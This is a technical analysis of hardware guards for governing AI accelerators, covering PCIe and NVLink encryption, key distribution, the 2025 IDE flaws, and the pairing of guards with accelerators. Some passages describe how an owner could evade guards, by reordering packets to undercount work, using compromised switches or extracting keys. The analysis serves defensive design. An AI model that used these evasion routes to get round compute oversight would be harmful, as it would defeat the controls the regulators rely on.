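The standards separate the key holder from the encryption hardware. Makaram and Harriman list the agent that sets up an IDE session and the encryption blocks in the ports as separate trusted components. In Intel's TDX Connect architecture, a provisioning agent manages SPDM from its own protected virtual machine. A guard scheme would move the agent to a different chip. It could use SPDM and IDE without TDISP, since Intel describes both as general operating-system features on which TDISP builds.

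An in-line guard could act as the accelerator's host, with one PCIe port facing the accelerator and another facing the CPU. On the accelerator's side, it would find the device, run SPDM as the requester and program the keys into the accelerator and the guard's own port. On the CPU's side, it would present itself as an accelerator and use a second set of keys. The accelerator would need no new protocol. The CPU's driver might need changes, because the guard must reproduce the accelerator's registers and memory closely enough for the driver to work.

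Alternatively, the guard could be a PCIe switch with a link stream on each side. Such a switch must decrypt each packet and re-encrypt it for the next hop, so the standards already allow for an in-line guard. But the guard would also have to block selective streams, because it couldn't read them.

Under both in-line arrangements, the owner's customers lose some privacy. A customer who now relies on a selective stream between the CPU and the GPU would have to let the guard see the plaintext.

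A key-broker guard must be able to reach the accelerator's mailbox but does not need to be on the link. The CPU can relay the SPDM messages without being able to read or alter the protected ones, or the guard can use the board's management bus, which also supports SPDM. The guard then checks the accelerator, generates six keys and programs them through IDE_KM.

Setting the keys at the CPU's end of the link is harder. Intel's *Root Complex IDE Key Configuration Unit Software Programming Guide* defines a register interface for configuring encryption in the root port, but a separate chip on the board would probably have to use it through software on the CPU. If the owner controls that software, the owner learns the keys and can load them into another device that imitates the root port. The guard should therefore send the keys only to a protected component of the CPU, after checking its attestation.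 The trusted software behind TDX Connect or SEV-TIO is well suited to receive them, but SPDM, IDE and TDISP do not define a message for an external guard to deliver them.

The designer could also leave key generation to the CPU's trusted software and have the guard sign an approval, which the accelerator would check before using the keys. The key-programming message that CHIPS Alliance describes has no field for such an approval, so this option would also need a new protocol and new accelerator firmware.

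| Step | In-line guard acting as host | Key-broker guard |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the accelerator's mailbox | Standard, through the guard's own port | Standard, through the CPU or the management bus |
| Check certificates and measurements | Standard | Standard |
| Prove the guard's identity | Optional in SPDM; the accelerator must insist on it | Optional in SPDM; the accelerator must insist on it |
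| Program the accelerator's keys | Standard | Standard |
| Program the keys at the other end | The guard configures its own port | New protocol between guard and CPU |
| Refresh the keys | Standard | Standard at the accelerator; new protocol at the CPU |
| Lock settings with TDISP | The guard acts as the host's security manager | New protocol to divide that role between guard and CPU |
| Refuse plaintext and other requesters | Accelerator change | Accelerator change |

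The in-line guard fits the standards better because it controls both ends of the link it protects. The key broker avoids the bandwidth problem but depends on the CPU to keep a secret from its owner. The scheme therefore also needs the cooperation of the CPU's manufacturer, and a flaw in the CPU's protection could reveal the link's keys.

Both designs also need the accelerator changes in the last row. To require the guard's certificate, the accelerator needs a way to determine which certificates to accept, and that depends on how the manufacturer issues identities.

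### What NVIDIA GPUs support

NVIDIA's usual method encrypts data before it crosses the PCIe link, rather than encrypting the PCIe packets themselves. The GPU can't read a protected virtual machine's memory, so the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine places an encrypted copy of the data in an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU's copy engine fetches the copy, checks its authentication tag, decrypts it and stores the data in protected GPU memory. Results return the same way. The driver and the GPU's firmware establish the key in an SPDM session when the driver starts.

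With TDISP and IDE, the GPU could read the virtual machine's memory directly while the ports encrypt the packets. Nertney and Mandakolathur attribute this approach's better performance to avoiding the extra copy. The CPU, GPU, firmware and driver must all support it, and any PCIe switch on the route must pass IDE traffic through.

Bounce buffers are a poor starting point for a guard because the driver holds the key, and the owner can run a modified driver in their own virtual machine. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver accepts no workloads until something sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. The attestation software normally does this, but users can also set the bit manually, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), so an owner could skip the attestation check. NVIDIA also describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, whereas a guard might need to repeat it during a long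 training run.

As of August 2025, neither the bounce-buffer mode for Blackwell GPUs nor the Hopper mode that protects eight GPUs together supported changing keys during a session. In the Hopper mode, a virtual machine had to restart to get new keys, and an application would crash if it used up its nonces. NVIDIA's threat model covers devices inserted on the PCIe bus to read traffic, but it excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

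The evidence on deployment of TDISP and IDE is mixed. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe them as an option for Blackwell in one passage and as a future feature in another. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list the B200 as generally available with bounce buffers and one GPU per virtual machine, but do not include TDISP or IDE among the supported features. Intel said in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect but that operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later that year. Intel (2025) still described the first production release as forthcoming in December, and Intel (2026) still labelled its specification for communication between the virtual machine and the hypervisor a draft in February.

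NVIDIA has since extended confidential computing to the HGX B300, with one or several GPUs per virtual machine, according to the *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported plans to protect a whole rack, with systems due from partners in the second half of 2026. Neither announcement establishes that the host link uses IDE. As of October 2026, there is clear evidence that bounce buffers are used in production, but it remains uncertain whether anyone runs NVIDIA GPUs with TDISP and IDE in production. An assessor should ask for the exact versions of the CPU, GPU, firmware and driver, because support in the silicon is not enough.

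### The IDE flaws of December 2025

Three flaws that Intel employees found in the IDE specification became public in December 2025. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes how each could lead a receiver to accept old or incorrect data, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) explains the causes in more detail.

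CVE-2025-9612, "Forbidden IDE Reordering", lets an attacker reorder packets without detection. Suppose an accelerator writes a result to the host's memory and then answers a query about whether it has finished. PCIe's ordering rules normally keep the answer from overtaking the write. But writes and answers have separate counters, so each packet can pass its authentication check even if they arrive out of order. The host would then learn that the work is complete and read an old result.

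CVE-2025-9613, "Completion Timeout Redirection", concerns the number that matches each answer to its request. If an answer takes too long, the requester stops waiting and may reuse the number for a new request. The late answer can then be mistaken for the answer to the new request, possibly in a different virtual machine's session.

CVE-2025-9614, "Delayed Posted Redirection", can occur when a device moves from one virtual machine to another. If the ports don't clear old packets and change keys properly, a delayed write from the old session can take effect in the new one.

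Intel and AMD rate all three flaws at 1.8 out of 10 on the current severity scale, CVSS 4.0. On the older version 3.1 scale, Intel rates them 3.0, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) lists the reordering flaw at 5.1, or medium. The scores are low partly because of the access an attacker needs. Intel assumes a privileged user of the machine and a highly complex attack. An owner who wants to bypass a guard already has that access, so the scores understate this part of the risk, though the attack remains complex. PCI-SIG, the body that maintains PCIe, warned that the flaws could let an adversary "breach isolation between trusted execution environments", according to The Hacker News.

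CERT/CC tells manufacturers to apply Erratum #1 to the PCIe 6.0 standard, and users to install the resulting firmware updates. PCI-SIG has also drafted an "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement", which it will include in versions 6.5 and 7.1. Intel lists Xeon 6 processors as affected, and AMD believes its EPYC 9005 series may be. CERT/CC lists NVIDIA as not affected, but has no statement from the company, and lists the status of many other suppliers as unknown. A designer who buys PCIe components for a guard should therefore ask specifically for Erratum #1, because a product can conform to the original IDE specification and still have the flaws.

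The flaws are of little use to an owner who has no authorized session, because they do not reveal keys or let anyone encrypt a new command. Without the key, the owner can only delay, repeat or rearrange packets that an authorized sender has already encrypted, and an accelerator on a board without a guard has no active session in which to accept them. The flaws therefore leave design C's main protection against rewiring intact.

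They could be more useful to an owner whose guard has already approved a session. Suppose an accelerator regularly writes a record of its computation to an in-line guard's memory, and the guard checks that the latest record is complete before reading it. If the owner made the reply to that check arrive before the write, the guard could read an old record and undercount the work. The next reading might correct the error, but the guard might already have approved more work by then. A delayed write could also carry a setting from one approved job into another, much like the mixed jobs in El-Hadedy's software model. The advisories do not describe an attack with that much control over an accelerator, but a guard can reduce the risk by numbering its records and resetting the accelerator between jobs.

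## Encrypting links between accelerators and through switches

A guard on only the host links controls which programs each accelerator receives, but not which accelerators work together. Suppose a licence limits training runs to eight accelerators, and the owner of a 72-accelerator rack starts nine jobs of eight. On the host links, each job appears to comply. If the accelerators accept any traffic that arrives over NVLink, the nine jobs can exchange results and become a single training run on 72 accelerators. An in-line guard might recognize the instructions that start the exchange, but a key-broker guard would not detect anything unusual.

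The peer links are also much faster. NVIDIA lists 3,600 gigabytes per second over NVLink for its Rubin GPU and 256 over PCIe. That 14-to-1 ratio is twice the H100's. A GPU can use NVLink to read and write another GPU's memory directly, so an accelerator with an approved host link could pass data to others that have none. In Design C, the encryption on the peer links must therefore also end inside the die. Large systems complicate this because their accelerators communicate through switches, which may or may not have access to the plaintext.

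### NVLink encryption from Hopper to Vera Rubin

Hopper GPUs such as the H100 leave NVLink unencrypted when several work together in confidential computing mode. This arrangement, called Protected PCIe, assigns a server's eight GPUs and four NVLink switches to one protected virtual machine and encrypts only their traffic with the CPU. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance, and a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* calls this an explicit trade-off to meet customer demand. Attestation covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. A guard could use attestation to check the machine at start-up, but not to detect a wire the owner adds later.

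Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware in NVLink itself. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, this hardware runs at or near the link's full speed. NVIDIA's software did not support it at first. One user reported that NVLink disappeared when they assigned eight GPUs to a confidential virtual machine, and a reply promised support in a later release. The thread later confirms that eight B200s work with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and B300.

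Asad and Grunseid (2026), of Confidential.ai, provide some independent evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They compared the performance of a server with eight B200s with and without confidential computing. With it enabled, direct transfers between GPUs lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth, which is consistent with encryption on the links. But they measured only performance and assumed the security worked, so their results do not establish what an attacker probing the wires would see.

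Asad and Grunseid also note that this mode stops network cards from accessing GPU memory directly. Data for another server must travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. This slows communication between servers, but it would help a guard because traffic that used to bypass the CPU must cross the host link.

Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. Its new Vera CPU supports confidential computing, unlike the Grace CPU in NVIDIA's earlier racks. NVIDIA presents the rack's 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and interconnects as a single security domain. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported that the platform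 was in full production. The evidence for its rack-scale encryption still comes from NVIDIA, because Asad and Grunseid tested an older and smaller system.

In these racks, the CPU and GPU communicate at 1,800 gigabytes per second over NVLink-C2C, a version of NVLink for connections between chips. NVIDIA also encrypts this connection, and uses IDE and TDISP for PCIe devices. A guard that controlled only the PCIe keys would therefore miss both the main host link and the peer links.

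Whether a guard could control the NVLink keys is much less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur cover the SPDM key exchange on the host link, but not who generates the NVLink keys, how long those keys last, or whether the switches hold them. In its account of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA promises "end-to-end encryption" for all the rack's connections together, so it is unclear whether a switch decrypts the data passing through it. None of these documents describes a way for an outside device to supply or approve an NVLink key. NVIDIA's deployment guides and open-source driver may contain more detail, and an assessor should check them before asking NVIDIA.

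### Encrypting each hop or the whole route

A switch between two accelerators can handle encrypted traffic in the same two ways as a PCIe switch. With hop-by-hop encryption, as in link streams, the switch decrypts each packet and re-encrypts it for the next link. With end-to-end encryption, as in selective streams, the two accelerators share a key and the switch forwards ciphertext.

MACsec, a common way to protect Ethernet networks, encrypts each link separately, so switches can still inspect the packets. Extreme Networks, which makes network switches, says an administrator gives both ends of a cable the same key, and each port blocks all traffic until the two ends have authenticated each other. Blocking traffic by default would also suit an accelerator's ports in a guard scheme. But the MACsec administrator chooses the keys, and in a governance scheme the administrator works for the adversary.

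| | Hop-by-hop | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that must protect keys | Accelerators and every switch | Accelerators only |
| What a probe on the wire can read | Traffic volume and timing, if the link also encrypts headers | Source, destination, size and timing |
| Owner installs their own switch | It can't communicate because it has no link keys | It forwards packets but can't read or alter them undetected |
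| Multicast | The switch encrypts a copy for each receiver | The receivers must share a key |
| Addition inside the switch | Possible | Needs a switch that holds keys, or special encryption |

NVIDIA shows 36 switches in a Vera Rubin rack, so hop-by-hop encryption would increase the number of devices an assessor must trust from 72 to 108. Each switch would need its own identity, secure boot and protected key storage. It would also have to reject unencrypted connections. Otherwise, an owner could plug an unapproved accelerator into a spare port, and the switch would encrypt and decrypt its traffic with the other accelerators.

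End-to-end encryption avoids this but, as on PCIe, leaves the headers readable. A cloud customer may consider readable headers a leak, but a guard could use them to see which accelerators communicate. As in IDE, the authentication tag should cover the destination and memory address, though it can't cover fields that switches legitimately change.

### Multicast and addition inside the switch

In multicast, an accelerator sends its data once and the switch makes a copy for each receiver. The switch can copy the data without reading it, but every receiver has to decrypt the same ciphertext, so they all need the same key. If each pair of accelerators has its own key, an accelerator sending data to the other 71 in its rack must encrypt and send it 71 times.

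Addition is harder to reconcile with encryption. During training, each accelerator typically processes part of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change, and all of them then need the sum of those changes. Engineers call this operation an all-reduce. In the usual ring method, the accelerators pass partial sums around a circle, and each of *n* accelerators sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of its own data. With 72 accelerators, that is:

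2 × 71 ÷ 72 ≈ 1.97

If the switches add the data, each accelerator sends its data only once, which cuts traffic by about 49%. This is consistent with NVIDIA's claim that SHARP, its technology for calculating inside the switches, can reduce all-reduce traffic by up to 50%. NVIDIA also claims up to 20% better execution time when accelerators split each layer of a model.

A switch can't get the right sum by adding ordinary ciphertexts. Suppose one accelerator encrypts the number 3 (0011) with the keystream 0110, which gives 5 (0101). Another encrypts 5 (0101) with the keystream 0111, which gives 2 (0010). The switch adds 5 and 2 and sends out 7 (0111). The correct sum is 8, but the receiver gets 1 if it removes the first keystream, 0 if it removes the second, and 6 if it removes both. The receiver would also reject the result because a switch without a key can't produce a valid authentication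 tag for it.

Some forms of encryption allow encrypted numbers to be added. For example, each sender could add a secret number to its data instead of using exclusive-or, and the receivers could subtract the total of the secret numbers from the sum. This works for whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. NVIDIA's switches add eight-bit floating-point numbers, which requires rounding, so the secret numbers would not cancel exactly. The receivers would also need some other way to check that the switch had added correctly.

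The practical alternative is to trust the switch with keys. Petrie and Aarne would make any switch that computes on data a flexHEG node, so that it can decrypt incoming data, do the calculation and encrypt the result. A designer could limit what the switches can decrypt by giving them keys only for all-reduce traffic and encrypting everything else end to end. The switches would still need protection comparable to the accelerators'.

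Some of these functions are unavailable in Blackwell's confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid report that it blocks multicast through the NVLink switches, so software that relies on multicast, such as a routine that combines an all-reduce with the next step of the model's calculation, must use another method. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, also uses multicast addresses to request addition in the switches, so the block probably affects that function too.

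The loss of multicast suggests that each pair of GPUs has its own key and that the switches only forward ciphertext. If the switches decrypted every packet, they could encrypt a separate copy for each receiver, and there would be no cryptographic reason to block multicast. This is weak evidence, since NVIDIA may not have finished encrypted multicast. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA advertises both NVLink encryption and SHARP but does not explain whether they work at the same time. If they do, the switches almost certainly have access to plaintext for at least part of the traffic.

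### UALink as an open alternative

UALink is an open standard that competes with NVLink. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025) describes systems of up to 1,024 endpoints in one to four racks and lists end-to-end encryption and authentication as features. The security layer, UALinkSec, uses AES-GCM. According to SemiWiki, it covers read and write requests and their responses.

UALink's threat model suits a guard scheme better than NVIDIA's, which excludes sophisticated physical attacks. GIXtools' *UALink releases inaugural GPU interconnect specification* quotes the consortium as aiming to protect traffic from a physical adversary, including one who has already installed an interposer (a device that sits in the middle of a connection and reads or changes the data).

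But a UALink system can comply with the standard without using all of this protection. The passage that GIXtools quotes describes confidentiality as provided "when enabled" and integrity, including replay protection, as optional. Synopsys, which sells a UALinkSec module to chip designers, calls encryption mandatory and authentication optional. The two descriptions are compatible if encryption is mandatory only when UALinkSec is switched on.

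Without authentication, an owner who knows what an accelerator is sending can replace it with something else, even without the key. Suppose the accelerator encrypts the message 1010 as 1100, and the owner wants the receiver to read 0011 instead. The two messages differ in their first and last bits, so the owner flips those bits in the ciphertext to get 0101, which the receiver decrypts as 0011. An interposer could do the same to longer messages, replacing an approved accelerator's data with data from an unapproved one.

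Tom's Hardware's *UALink has Nvidia's NVLink in the crosshairs* says that UALinkSec supports protected virtual machines controlled by the tenant. The tenant is again the wrong party to control the keys in a governance scheme. UALink can also divide a system into "virtual pods", groups of accelerators that the switches keep apart. Whoever configures the switches can presumably merge those groups, so a guard that limits cluster size should enforce the limit with keys.

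Chip designers can already buy the encryption hardware. Secure-IC's *UALinkSec ENGINE* is an AES-GCM block that handles up to 800 gigabits per second. Synopsys' *Securing UALink* lists two features of the company's module, key rotation and the ability to derive keys on the fly when nobody has programmed any. Deriving keys this way is meant to prevent data from leaving unprotected, but it could be a weakness in a guard scheme, because two accelerators that derived the same key might communicate without the guard's approval.

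None of these descriptions covers who issues UALink keys, which header fields stay readable, or whether a UALink switch may add data. The specification or its companion documents should contain the answers, which would determine how easily a guard could take over the key holder's role.

### Forming a cluster with flexHEG guards

Petrie and Aarne describe how guards could issue the keys for a whole cluster. They wrote the protocol for an Interlock that encrypts traffic on its way out of the enclosure, but it would also suit design C if the guards could load keys into the accelerators. It has seven steps:

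1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, using a unique identifier for each device.
2. Each guard reads the declaration and lists the devices to which it must send data.
3. Each guard obtains those devices' public keys. It can ask an external governance system, which returns the keys with an approval certificate and may limit the bandwidth or duration of the connections. Or it can look the keys up in a local table.
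4. Each guard generates a random AES-GCM session key and loads it into the engine that encrypts outgoing data.
5. Each guard encrypts its session key with the public key of every approved receiver and sends it to them.
6. The receiving guards decrypt the session keys and may check that the senders have approval.
7. The receiving guards load the session keys into the engines that decrypt incoming data.

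The choice in the third step determines how much control the scheme provides. An external governance system checks the proposed cluster before the work starts, so it could reject a request to connect the nine jobs in the earlier example. A local table proves only that each receiver is a known device, so the guards would have to enforce any limit on the cluster's size themselves. However, a local table works without a permanent connection to an outside authority.

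All sides also have to trust whoever supplies the table, which would normally be the manufacturer. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacture of the guards publish its own table, so that others can compare them. An owner who inserted a counterfeit device's public key into one table would then have to corrupt the others too.

The protocol uses slow public-key cryptography only to distribute the session keys. If all 72 accelerators in a rack communicate with each other, the fifth step requires 72 × 71 = 5,112 public-key encryptions. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need about 100 million encryptions, or roughly 10,000 per guard. Petrie and Aarne expect this overhead to matter only in very large clusters where every device communicates directly with every other, and they note that a central approval service could reduce it.

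Each accelerator has one key for everything it sends, because AI workloads often send the same data to many receivers. This makes multicast possible, but the accelerator must use a different nonce for each packet it encrypts. If it kept a separate counter for each of its 71 receivers and started them all at zero, it would use every nonce 71 times with the same key. The accelerator could avoid this by using one counter for all its traffic or by including the receiver's identifier in the nonce. With a single counter, the sequence arriving at each receiver would have gaps, so the packets would have to carry their counter values.

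A more serious weakness is that every receiver of a sender's data holds that sender's key. A compromised receiver can therefore read everything the sender transmits, including data meant for other accelerators, and can forge messages that appear to come from the sender.

### What one compromised device exposes

If each pair of accelerators in a rack of 72 has its own key, the rack needs:

72 × 71 ÷ 2 = 2,556 keys

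A system of 72 GPUs needs 72 keys if each sender has one key. With hop-by-hop encryption, it needs one key for each link between a GPU and a switch. The usual figure for Blackwell is 18 links per GPU, which gives 72 × 18 = 1,296 keys.

A Vera Rubin rack probably needs twice as many link keys, or 72 × 36 = 2,592. NVIDIA's diagram shows 36 switches, with every GPU one hop from every other, which suggests one link from each GPU to each switch. The bandwidth figures are consistent with this. NVIDIA gives 28.8 terabytes per second for a switch tray and 260 for the rack, which implies nine trays with four switches each. Each switch then handles 7.2 terabytes per second, or 100 gigabytes per second for each of the 72 GPUs, and 36 such links add up to a GPU's 3,600 gigabytes per second. An assessor should confirm both link counts with NVIDIA. Separate keys for each direction would double the key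 totals for pairs and links.

| Keys | Number for 72 accelerators | One compromised accelerator exposes | One compromised switch exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per pair, end-to-end | 2,556 | Its own traffic with the other 71 | Headers |
| One per sender, end-to-end | 72 | All traffic, if every accelerator sends to every other | Headers |
| One per link, hop-by-hop | 1,296 with 18 links per GPU; 2,592 with 36 | Its own traffic | Part of every accelerator's traffic |

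The owner of a governed cluster often already knows the data, so forgery is the greater danger. With sender keys, an owner who extracts the keys from one accelerator could build a device that impersonates any of the 72 to the others. With pairwise keys, the device could impersonate only the compromised accelerator, though this would still let the owner connect unapproved hardware to the cluster at that one position.

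To reduce the risk of forgery, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash (a short fingerprint) of what it has sent. A receiver that had accepted forged data would detect a mismatch between the hashes, although the protocol would have to allow for lost packets. Because this check happens after the data is accepted, a receiver could take in up to 1,800 gigabytes of forged data before detecting it if a Rubin GPU signed once a second. Signatures also do not stop a compromised accelerator from reading other devices' traffic.

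Pairwise keys seem practical for traffic between two accelerators. Each accelerator in the rack would store 71 keys of 32 bytes, or about 2.3 kilobytes, and even in a UALink system with 1,024 accelerators, each would store only about 33 kilobytes. A designer could then reserve shared keys for multicast and give each one only to the accelerators that need it. Pairwise keys also make it easier to exclude a compromised accelerator, because the others delete the keys they share with it, whereas with sender keys every accelerator that has sent it data must generate and distribute a new key.

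Under hop-by-hop encryption, one compromised switch in a Vera Rubin rack would hold 72 link keys. If the GPUs spread their traffic evenly, the switch could read about one thirty-sixth of the data each GPU sends, and the owner could make it relay that data to an unapproved accelerator. The switch carries 100 gigabytes per second for each GPU, nearly 40% of the bandwidth of that GPU's PCIe connection. That may be enough to connect two racks that the guards are supposed to keep apart. End-to-end encryption would prevent the switch from reading this data, except for any traffic that the guards had authorized it to add together.

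## Issuing keys and pairing an accelerator with its guard

All of these link keys depend on the accelerator recognizing its guard. Pairing binds an accelerator to one guard, or to a defined set of guards. Manufacturers already give devices identities, but no publicly known product covers the whole pairing procedure.

### From the factory to the rack

The procedure could have six steps:

1. The accelerator and the guard each receive a secret that no other device has.
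2. A certificate authority signs a certificate for each device's public key.
3. The manufacturer gives the accelerator the information it needs to recognize a guard, and locks it in.
4. An authority pairs the accelerator with a guard.
5. At each start-up, the two devices authenticate each other and derive new session keys.
6. A registry records the pairing.

Chip manufacturers already do the first two steps, and NVIDIA's GPUs do a version of the fifth, with the driver in place of the guard. The rest is inferred from how similar hardware works.

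CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the first two steps for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that designers can build into their chips. Test equipment programs a secret seed into fuses, memory cells that the factory can write only once. The chip derives a key pair from the seed and outputs a certificate request containing the public key, with a check value that shows the request came from the chip. A hardware security module, a hardened device that stores signing keys, verifies this value and signs the certificate. The test equipment then moves the chip into its production state. Fuses record the state, so the chip can't return to an earlier one. The seed must be unpredictable, and *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) recommends generating it with a hardware random number generator.

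According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each H100 GPU. A chain of five certificates leads from NVIDIA's root key, through the GPU model and the provisioning authority, to the individual GPU and its attestation key. The GPU derives the attestation key from its secret and the fingerprints of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The industry standard DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) uses the same idea, and NVIDIA's newer network cards follow it. For the security chips in its switch trays, NVIDIA has separate certificate authorities for each manufacturing facility, which should limit the damage if one facility leaks its signing key.

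Academic prototypes are a weaker guide. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed 51 designs for protected accelerators and found that most lacked essential support for correct attestation.

A second authority can also certify a device. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, would let a data-centre operator issue its own certificate and stop depending on the manufacturer's root key. Several authorities could certify the same device at once. The draft does not cover revocation, and its passage on installing certificates is unfinished. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says customers can add their own certificates to the ConnectX-9 network card, but NVIDIA doesn't support outside certificates on its external root-of-trust chips. A regulator could use a second certificate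 to help guards check accelerators, but the certificate would not determine which guards the accelerators accept.

In the fifth step, the accelerator must request the guard's certificate. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) explains that SPDM allows this either before the devices open an encrypted session or as part of opening it. A guard scheme needs the second option, because otherwise an owner could let a real guard answer the identity check and then open the session from another device.

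The two devices then derive as many session keys as they need from one shared secret. An H100 and its driver derive 44, including 32 for the engines that copy data. The identity keys only sign messages, so an owner who extracts a session key can't use it to impersonate either device in a later session.

### Three ways to recognize a guard

The manufacturer could install the same random secret in the accelerator and its guard, and at start-up each would prove to the other that it has the secret. This is simple, but an owner who extracts the secret from the accelerator can build a working substitute for the guard. If each pair has a different secret, the substitute works with only one accelerator, but somebody has to keep a copy of every secret to replace broken guards. For 10,000 pairs with 32-byte secrets, that list would be 320 kilobytes, and a thief who copied it could imitate every guard.

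Alternatively, the guard could generate its own key pair, and the manufacturer could write a fingerprint of the public key into the accelerator's fuses. Reading the fuses would reveal nothing secret. Replacing the guard would be harder, because nobody can rewrite a fuse. Caliptra has 16 slots for fingerprints of the keys that sign its firmware, and can revoke those keys individually. An accelerator could have similar slots for guards. It would also need a rule about who may fill an empty slot, or the owner could add their own key.

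With a certificate authority, the accelerator stores a fingerprint of the authority's root key and accepts any guard whose certificate leads back to that key. When a guard is replaced, the authority issues a certificate for the new one. But a key stolen from one guard would work with every accelerator. NVIDIA's attestation software checks with an online service whether certificates have been revoked. The owner of a governed accelerator could block that request, so the accelerator would have to stop working whenever it got no response.

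A designer can reduce this exposure with a pairing certificate. The authority signs a statement that, for example, accelerator 1234 accepts guard 5678 under pairing number 3. The accelerator checks the signature, its own identity and the pairing number. It also stores the highest pairing number it has seen, in memory that prevents the number from being lowered. When the authority replaces the guard, it issues a certificate with pairing number 4. Once the accelerator has seen that number, it rejects the old guard.

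| Method | Who can create a valid guard | What one leak exposes | How to replace a broken guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | Anyone who has the secret, including an owner who extracts it from the accelerator | One accelerator, or all of them if the factory's list leaks | Install a stored copy of the secret in a new guard |
| Guard's public key in fuses | Whoever may write to the fuses | One accelerator | Use a spare slot |
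| Root key of an authority | The authority | All accelerators, whether the leaked key belongs to a guard or to the authority | Issue a new certificate |
| Root key and pairing certificate | The authority | One accelerator if a guard's key leaks; all if the root key leaks | Issue a certificate with a higher pairing number |

The pairing certificate seems the best choice because it permits repairs without making every guard valid for every accelerator. However, if somebody steals a guard's key, the owner can decline to deliver the new certificate, and the accelerator will keep accepting the stolen key until its permission to operate expires. The counter needs little space. Caliptra reserves 16 bytes of fuses for a firmware version number, and a field of that size would allow 128 pairings at one bit each.

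The certificate should identify the accelerator by a key that does not change with its firmware, and the guard can check the firmware separately. The Open Compute Project points out that a certificate for a firmware-dependent key stops working when the firmware changes, and works again if somebody restores the old version. A repair could also break a pairing that depended on the measurements attestation software checks. NVIDIA fixes some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, which changes those measurements and caused failures with certain driver versions.

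### Replacing broken guards

The following example shows how much repair work a pairing system might create. The figures are assumptions, not measurements:

- A company has 10,000 accelerators, each with its own guard.
- Each guard has a 2% chance of failing in any year.
- The accelerators stay in service for five years.
- Replacing and re-pairing a guard takes three days.

The company needs 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 re-pairings a year, or about four a week. If the guards used shared secrets and nobody kept copies, every failure would leave an accelerator permanently unusable. After five years, the company would have lost:

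10,000 × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 961 accelerators

Keeping copies would avoid these losses, but repair staff would need access to the secrets about four times a week. With public keys in fuses, a few slots would be enough for ordinary failures. If a guard fails at most once a year, about 38 accelerators would need more than one replacement guard in five years, and about one would need more than two. Replacing every guard because of a design flaw would use another slot on every accelerator.

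If each failure stops only one accelerator, the company loses 600 accelerator-days a year, or 0.016% of its capacity. If each failure stops a rack of 72, it loses 43,200 accelerator-days, or 1.2%. The rack should therefore be able to continue without the affected accelerator. The company could also keep spare guards on site, since a spare can't authorize anything until the authority pairs it with an accelerator.

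An owner might report working guards as broken and keep them to practise extracting keys. The authority should therefore ask for the old guard before it signs a new pairing. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Caliptra has a "Scrap" state that erases the secrets in its fuses, but a badly damaged guard may be unable to enter that state or prove that it has.

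### Who controls the root key

Whoever controls the authority's signing key can certify a guard that approves everything, or refuse to certify any guard. The chip maker, a regulator or a group of parties could hold this key.

The chip maker has the most experience. NVIDIA already runs a certificate service for its devices and anchors the identities in its GB200 switch systems to its own certificate authority. But the company's home government could order it to certify a false guard or to stop serving a foreign customer. A regulator may be suitable for domestic rules, but under a treaty its government could use the key to exempt its own data centres.

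Several parties could share control through a threshold signature. They divide the private key into *n* shares, and any *k* of the parties can produce a signature together without any of them ever holding the whole key. Alternatively, each party could have its own key, and the accelerator could count signatures. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode that does this for firmware updates. It ignores unknown signers, counts each signer once and approves the update when it reaches *k* valid signatures. This method requires the accelerator to store more keys, but it shows who signed.

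Petrie and Aarne would prefer signatures that quantum computers can't break. This is especially important for a root key that nobody can change during the life of the hardware. Caliptra supports a quantum-resistant signature of 4,627 bytes alongside a conventional one of 96 bytes. Three of the longer signatures would take up only about 14 kilobytes.

Forging a pairing takes *k* parties, and blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1. If the scheme requires three of five signatures, both numbers are three. If it requires all five, a single party can block repairs. (Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block a firmware update at *n* − *k*, which is one too few: if two of the five refuse, the other three can still sign.)

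| Who holds the key | Coercion | Backdoor | Refusal to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its government can order it to certify a false guard | It can hide a second root key in the accelerator | Sanctions or bankruptcy can end repairs |
| Regulator | Its government can exempt its own data centres | It can certify a permissive guard, but needs the chip maker's help to alter the accelerator | It can deny guards to foreign owners |
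| Three of five parties | Somebody must coerce three parties | The chip maker can still hide a second root key | Three parties must refuse |

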